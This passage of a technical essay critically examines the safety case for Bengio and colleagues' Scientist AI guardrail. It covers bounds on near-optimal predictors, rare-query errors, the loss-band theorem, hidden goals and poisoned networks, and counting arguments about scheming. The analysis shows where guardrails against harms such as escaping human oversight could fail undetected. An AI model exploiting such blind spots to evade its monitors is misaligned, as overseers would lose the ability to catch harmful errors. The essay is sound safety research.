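They also show that a large total need not mean that the model predicts most texts badly, because KL divergence is an average that a few texts can dominate. They therefore measure the coverage profile, which is the share of true texts to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low. For N above e, this share is at most KL/ln(N/e). A divergence of 10 nats thus allows up to 51% of texts to be at least a billion times too improbable, while 0.1 nats allows up to 0.5%.

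The actual share can be far below this limit. If a coin rarely lands heads and the training data happen to contain only tails, the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero. Its KL divergence is then infinite, entirely because of the rare heads. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence grew in proportion to length while the coverage profile stayed about the same. A stable coverage profile is useful to someone who wants one correct answer out of many attempts. It is less reassuring for safety, because a low average can conceal enormous errors on a small share of texts.

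The Predictor in Scientist AI returns one probability per query, which makes long texts less of a problem for it than long deployments. The guardrail checks each release separately, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. A thousand releases that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000 if the increases added up. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole sequence of releases is safe, even when the guardrail uses the exact posterior.

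### Rare tasks

A rare context can also be the start of a long sequence, and then the effects of rarity and length compound. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) work out how severe the combined effect can be.

They consider a predictor trained on sequences from many tasks. Each sequence is generated by drawing a task, with a probability w specific to that task, and running it. The best possible predictor is a Bayesian mixture that starts with these probabilities and updates them as it reads. This mixture is Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable prediction method, if the tasks include every process that a computer can simulate and each is weighted by about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program.

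Li and Teng measure performance by the squared prediction error summed over the whole sequence. For the exact mixture, the total in any one task is at most 0.69 × log₂(1/w), because a few surprises are enough to identify the task. For a task with a weight of one in a billion, this is about 21, no matter how long the sequence. For a predictor whose excess log loss over the whole sequence is at most η bits, they prove that the total is at most about

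1.1 × ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ).

With η = 0.001 and the same task, the second term raises the limit to over a million.

A version of the extreme predictor above proves that this can happen. Suppose a task always produces one fixed sequence of bits, and the mixture gives the opening of that sequence a probability of one in a billion. The predictor matches the mixture everywhere except on the next million predictions along the sequence, which it replaces with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss and is reached with a probability of at most one in a billion, so the excess loss is at most 0.001 bits. But the opening always occurs in this task, so each of the million predictions adds a half to the squared error, for a total of 500,000. Li and Teng show that infinitely many tasks have openings about as improbable as the task itself, so the η/w bound can't be improved except in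 its constant.

The approximation adds at most 0.69η (0.0007 in this example) to the average error when tasks are weighted as in training. A benchmark that samples tasks in proportion to those weights would therefore show almost no difference between the approximate predictor and the ideal one.

Between these extremes, suppose no task is more than C times as common in testing as in training. The average error then exceeds that of a mixture built for the test tasks by at most

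0.69 × ( √(log₂ C) + √(Cη) )².

The limit includes a term in log₂ C because even the exact mixture was trained on other tasks too, and it takes some time to identify the current ones. For a family of tasks that makes up a thousandth of training, C is 1,000, and with η = 0.001 the limit is about 12 for sequences of any length. So the limit on the average over a family depends on how common the family is, even if every task in it is extremely rare. The predictor can still do very badly on a single task within the family.

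Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models with excellent benchmark scores do poorly in rare settings. The theorems are compatible with this explanation, but they describe the worst predictor in the near-optimal set rather than the one training would find.

### Epistemic caution in Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues address confident errors with the test of caution mentioned earlier, which they call ρ-epistemic caution. At ρ = 0.1, a Predictor fails on a query if it reports a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1, or above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. It is cautious at that level if the share of deployment queries on which it fails goes to zero as training compute grows. A weaker version, for a fixed amount of training, requires only that this share stay below a chosen limit.

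They prove in Proposition 4.14 that the Predictor is cautious in the first sense. The proof relies on Assumption 4.13, the convergence assumption described earlier, under which all but a vanishing share of deployment queries have errors within a shrinking margin. Any failure at level ρ is an error of more than ρ/2, so once the margin is smaller than ρ/2, every failure belongs to the vanishing share. The three-line proof is valid, but nearly all of its conclusion is already contained in the assumption.

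If the deployment queries follow a fixed distribution, Assumption 4.13 holds as long as training drives the loss to zero. By Requirement 3.34, a Predictor whose loss goes to zero converges on each query. The queries form a countable family, so some finite number of them make up 99.9% of deployment, and the Predictor eventually becomes accurate on all of those. The same argument works for 99.99%, or any other fraction below 100%. That training drives the loss to zero is itself an assumption about optimisation.

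It requires much more if people choose their queries in response to the Predictor. In the earlier example, the predictor is wrong only about query t after t rounds of training. A user who always asks the query it currently gets wrong sees an error of 0.98 in every round, even though the loss goes to zero.

Convergence in the limit also says nothing about any particular Predictor. If the training objective is log loss, the budget argument fills some of this gap. A failure at a small level ρ adds at least 0.19ρ nats on that query, the cost of understating a probability of ρ by half. So if no query is more than C times as common in deployment as in training,

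share of deployment queries that fail ≤ C × ε/(0.19ρ).

At ρ = 0.01 and C = 1, an excess loss of 10⁻⁴ nats allows up to 5% of queries to fail, and 10⁻⁶ nats allows up to 0.05%. With C = 1,000, an excess loss of 10⁻⁶ nats allows up to about half to fail. To use this bound, which Bengio and colleagues do not give, a developer would have to measure the excess loss and the difference between the two distributions. The excess loss is usually unknown, as explained at the start, and the difference between the distributions is hard to know before deployment.

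Bengio and colleagues accept in Remark 4.15 that the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries, and compare it to a well-established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested. They recommend wide confidence intervals for safety-critical uses, and show that decisions with a margin for error are reliable except with some small probability. But a margin protects only against errors smaller than itself. Larger errors can still occur on the queries within that small probability, and nothing limits their size. Corrections for finite computation are outside the paper's scope.

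The design helps by giving safety-relevant queries a minimum share of training. If that share is 0.01 and the excess loss is 10⁻⁴ nats, the average divergence on those queries is at most 0.01 nats, which constrains the guardrail's typical answer. But a subset containing one in a million of those queries would make up only 10⁻⁸ of training, and the same excess loss allows an average divergence of 10,000 nats there. Average accuracy therefore cannot rule out a harm that needs only one bad answer. Bengio and colleagues instead argue that the harms they are most concerned about would need many coordinated errors.

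## What share of near-optimal predictors would be harmful

Some near-optimal predictors are badly wrong on rare inputs, but training might hardly ever produce one. The risk depends on what share of the near-optimal set is harmful, and on whether training produces harmful predictors disproportionately often. Bengio and colleagues base their safety theorem for Scientist AI on estimates of both.

### The shape of the set

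Near the target, the near-optimal set is roughly an ellipsoid. For questions with two possible outcomes, the curvature of the loss in context x is D(x)/(p(1−p)), so a predictor q has an excess loss of about

Σ D(x) (q(x) − p(x))² / (2p(x)(1−p(x))), summed over contexts.

The predictors for which this sum is at most ε fill an ellipsoid with one axis for each context. Its half-width along the axis for context x is the largest error possible there if the predictor is exactly right everywhere else:

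√( 2εp(1−p)/D(x) ).

At ε = 10⁻³ and p = 1/2, the half-width is 0.07 for a context that makes up a tenth of the training data. For a context that makes up one ten-thousandth, it is 2.2, which is wider than the range from 0 to 1. The approximation fails for errors this large, but the exact limits still allow any forecast between 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

These half-widths describe extreme members of the set. In a predictor drawn at random from the ellipsoid, every context contributes equally to the excess loss on average, however rare it is. Suppose ten common contexts make up half of training, a million rare ones make up the other half, and every true probability is 1/2. At ε = 10⁻³, a typical member of the set is off by about 0.0001 in each common context and by about 0.03 in each rare one. The rare contexts account for 99.999% of its excess loss. So predictors in the set differ mostly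 on rare inputs, but a typical one is only slightly wrong on each. Some members assign a probability of 0.01 to an outcome whose true probability is 1/2 in about 1,200 of the rare contexts and are right everywhere else, but they occupy a tiny share of the volume.

In a context far rarer than these, with a weight of 10⁻¹², near-optimal log loss puts practically no constraint on even a typical predictor's output. The share of predictors that are dangerously wrong there depends on how one measures volume. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, one predictor in a million predicts a risk below one in a million. If every log-odds value from −20 to 20 is equally likely, about 15% of them do.

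### Loss bands and the safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by measuring volume with the distribution from which a network's random initial weights are drawn. They fix a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a threshold A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. They compute both probabilities of H from the posterior, and apply the threshold to the whole deployment rather than to a single answer.

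They then sort Predictors into loss bands, narrow intervals of training loss, and define two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, within any band and at any step.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

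To prove this, we can write the probability as a sum over bands. Each term is the probability that training lands in that band, times the share of Predictors there that are dangerous. Before training, that share is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Since the band probabilities sum to one, the total is at most C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each loss band, and training multiplies this share by at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. Training is supposed to change the loss, so comparing Predictors within bands separates this intended effect from any tendency to favour dangerous Predictors among those with the same loss.

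The proof is correct, and Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" given the limit on enrichment. The difficulty is in the values of R_shell and C_bad. Suppose R_shell were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ but one training run in a hundred still produced a dangerous Predictor. The theorem would still hold, with a C_bad of at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, accordingly describes it as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

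Nobody can measure R_shell directly for a large network, because random networks almost never have a low loss. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that random initial weights have about a one in 10^(360 million) chance of giving a model within 0.01 nats, in KL divergence, of Pythia 31M, a small language model. The loss band around such a model is larger than this neighbourhood, but still far too small for random sampling to find. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, perhaps with methods from statistical physics. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

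### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that the harms in question require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and suppose that severely harming 100 initially healthy users takes 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

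Their Appendix B replaces this illustration with a geometric argument. It bounds the share of dangerous Predictors in a band after training by

exp( K_train + K_init + ln N_H − d_B Ψ_B ).

The last term makes the share small. d_B is the number of independent ways Predictors in the band can differ, roughly the number of queries, and Ψ_B is the rate at which dangerous Predictors become rarer as d_B grows. N_H is the number of distinct error patterns that would lead to H. K_init allows for random initial weights that favour dangerous Predictors more than a neutral distribution would. K_train allows for accidental clues during training. Any feature that training responds to, such as the size of the gradient, could raise the probability that a Predictor in the band is dangerous by a factor of at most e^(K_train).

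The appendix works out the last term for a simple case. Picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow of fixed length in d_B dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Harm depends on m_H of these dimensions, where m_H, the harm-coordination dimension, is the effective number of independent errors that harm requires. On average, the harm-related dimensions hold a share m_H/d_B of the squared length. The chance that they hold a larger share v is at most

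exp( −(d_B/2) × KL(m_H/d_B || v) ),

where the KL divergence is between two coins with these chances of heads. With a million queries, of which 100 matter for harm, the average share is 0.0001, and the chance of a share above 1% is at most about 10⁻²⁰⁶⁰.

The paper's version of this lemma swaps the two coins, which makes the bound too strong. With d_B = 100, m_H = 2 and v = 0.2, the exact probability is 0.8⁴⁹, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, but the paper's formula gives an upper bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. The correction does not affect the general argument, because for a fixed v the corrected bound still shrinks exponentially as d_B grows.

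### Whether rare safety queries break the argument

Real loss bands are wider in some directions than in others. In Remark B.4, Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful predictors can stop being sparse if harmful errors lie along flat, high-volume directions of the loss. Rare queries are flat directions because they contribute little to the average loss, so the warning could apply to rare safety queries.

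A short calculation shows when it does. The lemma treats v as a fixed share of the total error, but a guardrail fails when the error on its own question reaches a certain size, whatever the errors elsewhere. Rescale each error by the excess loss it adds, which turns the ellipsoid into a sphere. Suppose each of the m_H harmful errors adds k nats on its query, and these queries are each w times as common as the average query. Together, the harmful errors then need a share m_H × wk/(d_B ε) of the excess loss. This exceeds the average share, m_H/d_B, by a factor of

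r = wk/ε.

If r is below 1, the lemma gives no bound, because a typical Predictor in the band already has errors this large on those queries. If r is above 1 and harm involves only a small fraction of all queries, the bound is about

exp( −(m_H/2)(r − 1 − ln r) ).

By this calculation, dangerous Predictors are rare when the excess loss is small compared with the loss that harmful errors would add, regardless of the number of queries.

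The table applies the formula to the guardrail error discussed earlier, in which the predictor reports a risk of 10⁻⁶ when the true risk is 10⁻³. Each such error adds 0.0059 nats to the loss on the query where it occurs, and harm requires 100 of them. The figures are rough because the loss is not exactly quadratic for errors this large.

| Frequency of each safety query, relative to the average | Excess loss ε (nats) | r | Approximate limit on the dangerous share |
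|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 5.9 | 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| 1/10 | 10⁻³ | 0.59 | none |
| 1/10 | 10⁻⁵ | 59 | 10⁻¹¹⁷¹ |
| 1/1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.59 | none |

When wk is below ε, rare safety queries are therefore flat directions of the kind Remark B.4 describes. Reserving a minimum share of training for safety queries as a group does not prevent this.

Where the lemma gives no bound, dangerous Predictors may still be rare, because the errors must all go in the harmful direction. If each of 100 errors is independently and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all are too low is about 10⁻³⁰. But the exponent in this probability is proportional to m_H rather than to the much larger d_B. Bengio and colleagues expect K_train and ln N_H to be at most of the order of m_H. These terms would be negligible beside an exponent proportional to d_B, but they could cancel one proportional to m_H unless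 r is large.

### One cause behind many errors

All of these small numbers also depend on the errors being roughly independent. A neural network answers every query with the same weights, so one internal cause can produce thousands of errors. For example, a guardrail for the mental-health chatbot might misclassify politely expressed distress as calm, and so wrongly approve many replies to many users.

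If one Predictor in a million in some loss band had this flaw, and the flaw led to H, R_shell would be at least one in a million, and the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would be irrelevant. The definition of m_H allows for this, since it counts only independent errors. But with a single cause m_H is 1, so the argument from coordination fails because there are no longer several independent errors whose probabilities can be multiplied.

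Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole pattern of errors must persist without adding too much loss, whether the errors come from a hidden goal, an ordinary approximation error or a drift in how the network interprets words. Such a pattern would also tend to make the Predictor's answers inconsistent across paraphrases, entailments and contradictions, and the training objective penalizes that inconsistency. They add that a hidden goal would have to either appear in the Predictor's stated reasons, which people can audit, or show up as errors.

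This reply works well against a broad flaw. A Predictor that underestimates harm in general would also be wrong on common safety queries, and correcting the shared cause would fix many answers at once, so training should make that correction quickly. The reply is weaker against a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, because such a flaw adds very little loss. Bengio and colleagues say that a systematic misunderstanding aligned with H must be rare within the relevant loss bands, but the theorem needs this assumption and they do not prove it.

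Their other reply is that no training signal favours harm. They formalise this as a symmetry condition, which requires training to treat a Predictor and its relabelled version the same way whenever the relabelling changes future events but leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses is one such relabelling. In their example, published forecasts influence whether a number moves up or down at random. Training that meets the condition cannot favour a Predictor that steers the number towards +5 over one that steers it towards −5.

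The condition does not protect against steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. More generally, its strength depends on how many equally likely alternatives to H the symmetries provide. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence a critical caveat but do not analyse it. Escape from human oversight has no obvious mirror image. The symmetry also cannot rule out accidental enrichment, in which training favours some ordinary property, such as simplicity, that happens to accompany dangerous errors.

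### Counting networks instead of functions

The ellipsoid's volume is a volume in the space of functions, where each function assigns a probability to every query. Training searches over network weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. A single point in function space can therefore fill a large volume in weight space if most settings produce that function.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks near a minimum. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the law as

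V(ε) ≈ ε^λ × (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m, the multiplicity, affects only the logarithm. Multiplying the permitted excess loss by a therefore multiplies the volume by about a^λ, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) explains. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) states a similar law for the log loss of models that predict sequences. In a regular model, where every weight affects the predictions in its own way, λ is half the number of weights. This matches the ellipsoid, whose half-widths each grow with √ε.

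Neural networks are usually not regular. With two weights between −1 and 1 and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂², the loss is below ε in a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the network multiplies its weights and the excess loss is (w₁w₂)², the excess loss is zero wherever either weight is zero. The low-loss area is then 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the first area is 0.000003 and the second is 0.032, about ten thousand times as large. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) uses a similar pair of two-weight losses to show that a lower λ means a larger low-loss region near the minimum.

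The share of harmful predictors can shrink or grow as ε falls, depending on whether their λ is higher or lower than that of harmless ones. If it is higher by 5, each tenfold reduction in ε cuts their share by a factor of about 100,000. If it is lower, because a simpler rule produces them, their share can grow until ε approaches the excess loss that their own errors add. Once ε is below that excess loss, they are no longer in the set. The mouse that always runs to the top-left corner of the maze follows such a simple rule, which fails only in rare cases.

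Scherlis and Belrose provide some evidence that networks with hidden failures occupy less of weight space. They trained one image classifier in the ordinary way and a second, "poisoned" one with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on the training images. By the end of training, the region of weight space containing networks that behaved much like the poisoned one was smaller than the corresponding region for the ordinary one, though it had been larger for much of training.

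The comparison is only suggestive. The poisoned network failed on a wide range of ordinary images, which may take much more complexity than failing on a few rare queries. Scherlis and Belrose also do not know how close their volume estimates are to the true values. And the volume of one region does not determine the share of a whole class of networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes, in a related context, that many minima can have a large total volume even if each one is small.

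### Whether training follows volume

The volume hypothesis is that training finds networks that generalize well mainly because such networks fill most of the low-loss region. If it were exactly true, C_bad would be close to 1. One way to test the hypothesis is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, and so samples purely by volume.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein, using at most 32 training examples, had found that guess-and-check generalized worse than gradient descent. Yang and colleagues, using much more data, had found that the typical low-loss network often did as well as a trained one. Pakman and colleagues studied image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate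 how many of these networks classified every training image correctly and also reached a given accuracy on new images. Because the networks they compared all classified the training images perfectly, they fell roughly within one loss band.

| Task (smallest network) | Training images | Accuracy of typical perfect-fit network | Accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
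| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap shrank with more data in most cases, which supports the volume hypothesis for large datasets. But the results are less reassuring about C_bad. The number of perfect-fit networks fell off rapidly on either side of the typical accuracy, so gradient descent was landing on networks that are very rare within the band, even though the new images played no part in training. Training can therefore greatly enrich a property that no training signal rewards. Here the property was desirable and the networks were tiny, but the absence of a signal for harm does not by itself make C_bad small. A smaller gap in accuracy also does not necessarily mean less enrichment, because the networks clustered more tightly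 around the typical accuracy as the data grew.

How well guess-and-check generalizes also depends on the network's architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that guess-and-check generalizes worse as the network gets wider, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, and better as the network gets deeper.

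Gradient descent does not sample by volume. Scherlis and Belrose show that on a quadratic loss, gradient descent removes errors exponentially faster in steep directions than in flat ones. In the flattest directions, a network stays close to where it started. Its answer to a rare safety query may then depend mostly on its initial weights and on what it has learned from more common queries, and hardly at all on the volume of the near-optimal set.

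### The dispute over counting arguments

Arguments from volume have also been central to a debate about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In a 

report, Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument that many different goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would make it earn high reward without scheming. If so, training should be more likely to produce a schemer, other things equal.

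Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are about 10^(430 million) ways to assign an answer to every possible sum, and nearly all of those that fit the examples get most other sums wrong. Yet networks trained on such data do generalize. They blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

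Several commenters on the essay objected that it counts functions when it should count networks. More settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complex one, so a count over networks predicts that networks will generalize, but it might still favour schemers. A critic of this reply asked what counting adds once some possibilities are far more probable than others.

Bengio and colleagues also use a counting argument, but to reach the opposite conclusion. The argument about scheming assumes a capable system with goals and is based on the number of goals it could have. In their argument for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues instead take predictors with a given loss and count the ways their errors could fall. Belrose and Pope's objection applies to the reasons for thinking R_shell is small, because treating every direction on the sphere as equally likely and treating the 10,000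 errors as independent are both forms of indifference. The objection doesn't apply to the definition of R_shell, which uses the actual distribution of initial weights.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that a count means little without knowledge of the selection process. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from inside the circle. The author adds in the comments that perhaps only a minute fraction of the possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

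This counts against confident estimates in either direction, but volume can still be useful because the selection process can be studied. Bengio and colleagues propose choosing a harmless property to stand in for danger, comparing networks with the same loss, and checking whether gradients, curvature or the state of the optimizer predict which networks have that property. If they do, K_train is large for the property, and its share of the band before training is a poor guide to how often training will produce it.

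## What trained language models show

Most examples so far have used an excess loss of 10⁻⁴ nats. The excess loss of trained language models is probably hundreds of times larger, although nobody knows the exact figure. Researchers have trained the same model several times with different random seeds, so we can measure directly how much predictors with similar losses differ.

### Estimating the entropy of text

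For a language model, the lowest possible expected loss is the entropy of the text, which nobody can calculate directly. Researchers instead train many models of different sizes, measure their losses and fit a curve:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, so E is an estimate of the entropy, often called the floor. The last two terms together estimate ε.

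The best-known fit comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used over 400 training runs in 2022. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published values give a floor of 1.69 nats per token and an excess loss of 0.25 for Chinchilla.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of these runs from the colours in a published chart and refitted the curve. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents enough to bias the predictions, and that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. The table compares the fits. The last two columns apply each curve to Chinchilla and convert the result with Pinsker's inequality.

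| Fit | Floor (nats per token) | Predicted loss at 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens | Chinchilla's excess loss | Average TV from target, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 2.580 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Same fit without rounding | 1.693 | 2.531 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 2.530 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

For a model in the middle of the tested range, the last two curves predict losses within 0.001 nats of each other, but the losses at which they level off differ by 0.12 nats. The training runs therefore determine the curve well within the tested range but poorly where it levels off.

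Different scaling curves can also fit the same training runs about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard method returns. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training budget in the data. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss then differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. The floor, which is the loss a curve approaches as computation grows without limit, comes from the same extrapolation, so it is unlikely to be any better determined.

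Developers can plan their training without settling this, because the loss floor E doesn't affect the best way to divide a computing budget between parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main Chinchilla results hold under three ways of counting parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut, popular with large AI companies, that estimates only the exponents and not E.

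The lowest achievable loss also depends on how much context the predictor sees. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how the entropy of the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer, and notes that a trained model's loss gives only an upper bound on this entropy. The lowest achievable loss is therefore lower for a model that reads a whole book than for one that reads a single paragraph. Compression programs give another kind of estimate, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that they have to learn the language as they go, whereas a language model has learned it in advance.

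### How far recent models are from the floor

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimate the entropy of web pages collected in August 2026. They measure loss per byte so that they can compare models with different tokenizers. Using 28 groups of models with at most 15 billion parameters, their best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.352. But a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334 on the same pages. No predictor can have an average loss below the entropy, so they lower the top of the range to 0.334.

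The table converts their figures to nats per token, assuming 4.8 bytes per token. The last column uses the best estimate of the floor.

| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Excess loss, best estimate (nats per token) | Excess loss, range | Average TV from target, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M (average over seeds) | 0.588 | 1.3 | 1.2–1.6 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.65 | 0.43 |
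| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.51 | 0.34 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.11 | 0.03–0.38 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.08 | 0–0.35 | 0.20 |

For the best model here, the uncertainty about ε is larger than the estimate. If ε is 0.08, the KL divergence over a passage reaches 2 nats after about 25 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then no longer limits the total variation distance. That excess loss would also allow the model, in one context out of every 175, to give a probability of one in a million to a token that is certain to come next. The average loss does not rule out such concentrated error, though there is no reason to think that real models have it.

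In the corrected fit, about half of Chinchilla's excess loss comes from the term for limited data. That half would not count as excess loss in Scientist AI, where a shortage of data changes the target instead.

Checking a model's calibration does not reveal the excess loss either. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied a simple correction to the stated confidence of 45 public models, and it never lowered the loss by as much as 0.05%. More flexible corrections never lowered it by as much as 0.34%. So the models seem to be fairly well calibrated, although this kind of test can miss errors. But a forecaster in the town who gives rain a probability of 0.22 every morning is perfectly calibrated, and she still has an excess loss of 0.145 nats because she ignores the sky.

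### Seeds that move apart while they improve

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models that differ only in their seed. They used models from PolyPythia, a public collection of small language models, with five seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. At checkpoints from the start of training to step 128,000, they gave every model the same 4,662 tokens of held-out text and averaged, over the text, the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models with different seeds.

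The seeds went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, each model gives nearly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the seeds are fairly close together.
2. From step 16 to step 256, they converge sharply. They are learning how common each token is, without yet using the context.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they diverge sharply as they start to use context, each in its own way.
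4. After that, they slowly converge again. This phase begins at about the time the models get better at using text from much earlier in the passage. Larger models converge faster, and the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

The log loss fell through all four phases, so in the third phase the seeds moved away from each other while each got closer to the target.

The town example shows how two forecasters can disagree more as their losses fall. Two forecasters who always say 0.22 agree perfectly, but only because they make the same mistake, and each has an excess loss of 0.145 nats. If they start looking at the sky and become the two forecasters from the first example, their excess losses fall to 0.046 and 0.045 nats, but they disagree by 0.1 on clear mornings and by 0.13 on overcast ones.

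Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped the results by how common the actual next token was. On frequent tokens, the predictions of models trained from different seeds became very similar and stayed that way. On infrequent tokens, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at step 0, despite tens of thousands of training steps and a lower loss on those tokens. The models had agreed at step 0 only because untrained models spread their probability almost evenly.

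Models trained from different seeds also ended up closer on function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Among the tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues list as examples, the highest divergence is more than 200 times the lowest. The overall pattern was similar when they tested the models on choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It also appeared in a family of models that fill in missing words, although there they could observe only the last two phases.

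These models are weak evidence about near-optimal ones because, by the estimate above, even the largest has an excess loss of about 1.3 nats per token, about 16 times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The learning rate also changes during the early phases, which may explain part of the pattern.

The experiment shows that models trained with different seeds differ more about rare tokens, but it leaves open how much they differ on rare inputs. A rare token can follow an ordinary input, as when "xylophone" appears after a sentence about a school concert, and the right answer to a question nobody has asked before might be a common token such as "yes".

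### Disagreement in larger models

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the divergence between many pairs of models from the probabilities the models gave to 10,000 texts. The divergence between versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained with different random seeds was about 0.1 bits per byte at the end of training. For comparison, the paper estimates the texts' entropy at about 0.71 bits per byte.

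| Comparison | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Different seeds, 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
| Different sizes in the same family | 0.15–1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 |
| Before and after storing the weights in 8 bits (median) | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of models of different types (median) | 2.2 |

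The rows come from different collections of models, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, storing a model's weights less precisely seems to change its predictions more than retraining it with another seed. Safety test results for the original model may therefore not hold for the compressed one.

Kishino and colleagues excluded two of the nine seeds because their loss had spiked during training. They also found that the weights kept changing late in training while the predictions barely changed, which fits the earlier point that many settings of the weights compute almost the same function.

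Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in larger models by pooling the predictions of several seeds and calculating the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to each seed. When predictions are close, the divergence between two seeds is about twice this average, after a correction for the small number of seeds. That gives 0.086 bits per byte for the 410-million-parameter model, close to the 0.1 that Kishino and colleagues found on different texts.

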